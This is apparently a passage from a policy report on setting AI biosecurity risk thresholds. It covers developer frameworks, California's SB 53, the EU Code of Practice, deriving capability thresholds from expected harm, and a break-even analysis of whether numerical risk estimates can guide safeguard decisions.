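The earlier model had also set off an alert that comes before the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it did no worse on the VCT and better on another biology benchmark. Google DeepMind had changed its framework in between, and describes the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". This differs from calibration against observed frequencies, which isn't possible here because there are no AI-enabled epidemics to compare the alert with. The change may well have been an improvement,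 but without numbers, outsiders can't tell how much more risk a model must now pose to set off the alert. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest update, similarly objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The rule also stops being informative if tests become too easy to rule anything out, because every new model then gets the same rating, whether the chance that it is dangerous is 6% or 96%. Companies then need harder tests or another way to decide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage of a model's use and new "safety cases", written arguments that the risk is acceptably low. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes three newer biology tests. In one of them the model gives probabilities, but for whether 21 unpublished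 experiments will support a hypothesis, not for whether anyone will come to harm.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't set a numerical threshold for likelihood.

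The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more explicit about likelihood. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the result as a number, a score or a description such as "unlikely", so a company can comply without stating a percentage.

OpenAI's framework shows how one company applies both sets of rules. OpenAI writes that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and, where appropriate and practicable, expresses these estimates as three tiers of capability. The upper two tiers have the same wording as the High and Critical thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, although those thresholds are for harm to thousands of people and the legal definition starts at 50 deaths. If OpenAI had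 derived the tiers from expected harm, the lower severity threshold would probably have led to lower capability thresholds. The capability thresholds could still be the same if any model that helps a novice kill 50 people could also help one kill thousands.

The legal definitions also limit the use of existing forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in its survey about more than 100,000 deaths, about 2,000 times the threshold in SB 53. An attack that kills more than 50 people must be at least as likely, but the survey doesn't show how much more likely.

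### Letting risk estimates set the thresholds

In 2024, Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise between deciding by risk estimates and deciding by capability. A company would first choose a risk threshold, meaning the most expected harm or the highest probability of a given harm that it would accept. It would then use a risk model to estimate which capability would push the risk over that limit, and set its capability threshold there. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability threshold, because companies can test an AI model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues follow this approach and stress that their calculations of expected harm should inform thresholds, not determine whether a company releases an AI model.

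The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected can illustrate the method. Their panel's estimate of outbreak risk rose by about 0.02 percentage points for each additional 1% of novices who could complete the core laboratory tasks with AI. If a company will accept at most 0.1 points of added annual risk, its capability threshold should be

0.1 / 0.02 = 5 percentage points more novices succeeding than without AI.

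If the 0.02 estimate is too high or too low by a factor of three, the right threshold could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. The capability threshold is no more accurate than the estimate it is based on. But the company has to settle the estimate only once, before it has a finished model to sell, and critics know which number to dispute.

Testing against the threshold would be difficult too, because a trial would need more than 500 people in each group to reliably detect a 5-point rise. A company would probably have to use cheaper tests instead, and would need evidence that those tests predict success in the laboratory.

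### Whether to publish a number at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no well-tested theory, so only judgement is left, and nobody can measure how good people's judgement is about events that rare. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. They prefer policies that are worthwhile even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

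The probability of an epidemic is somewhat easier to estimate than that of extinction, because natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and failed attacks provide data on some of the steps involved. The estimate still depends largely on judgement, and JASON's objection to relying on untested models of rare events applies to it. The worry about false precision is also justified, because most documents that quoted figures from the 2005 Lugar survey left out how widely the answers varied.

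Defenders of numerical estimates answer that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. If a government accepts the other figures in the calculation but declines the $2 billion safeguard, it is acting as if the relevant risk were below 0.3%. But a government might decline because it thinks the safeguard doesn't work, and the implied probability is only an upper limit, not an estimate. Their better argument is that other people can criticise a stated number. Because Righetti published his inputs, a reader can find the mislabelled row in his summary and work out that the final probability doesn't depend on it. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can check its decision about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this way.

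Google DeepMind takes a position between the two sides. It calls its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain" but uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention. Its Gemini 3 Pro report does not include the figures. It doesn't attempt to model the harm from AI that automates AI research numerically, because there are no historical data.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the price of the safeguard. Suppose that estimates of the risk a safeguard would address run from 0.005% to 1%, as wide as the middle half of the panel's answers in Parry and colleagues' survey. With the same $1 trillion catastrophe and a safeguard that removes two thirds of the risk, the break-even points are:

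| Cost of the safeguard per year | Break-even risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.003% | Buy it on any estimate in the range |
| $2 billion | 0.3% | Depends on the estimate |
| $10 billion | 1.5% | Do without it on any estimate in the range |

Even a 200-fold disagreement doesn't affect the decision about the cheapest and most expensive safeguards, so calling the estimates useless for policy is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is much more persuasive for the $2 billion safeguard, because officials could pick whichever expert supports what they already want to do. Using the mean would settle the matter in principle, but in the example with three possible risks, the decision changed when the chance of the highest risk fell below 4.5%, and no existing evidence could show whether that chance is 4% or 10%.

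Refusing to give a number doesn't help the government in this position, because it still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. Policies that are worthwhile whatever the risk from AI, such as better monitoring for natural outbreaks, are easy to support, but a filter that blocks biology questions is worthwhile only if that risk is real.

Even when estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, a government can use them to calculate how much better evidence is worth. In the three-value example, buying the safeguard now has an expected net benefit of $1.4 billion a year. If the government could first learn which value is correct, it would buy the safeguard only when the risk is 4%, and the expected net benefit would rise to $2.5 billion a year. Perfect information would therefore be worth about $1 billion a year. No trial could provide perfect information, but research that achieved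 1% of that benefit would be worth about $10 million a year, enough to pay for five trials at $1.9 million each, which is METR's figure for the cost of the Active Site trial.

An adviser in this situation should report the break-even point with the estimates, and how many panel members are above and below it. "Seventeen of our 40 members put the relevant risk above 0.3%, the level at which this safeguard's expected benefit equals its cost" is harder to mistake for a measurement than "the risk is 0.2%", and it focuses discussion on the disagreement that affects the decision.
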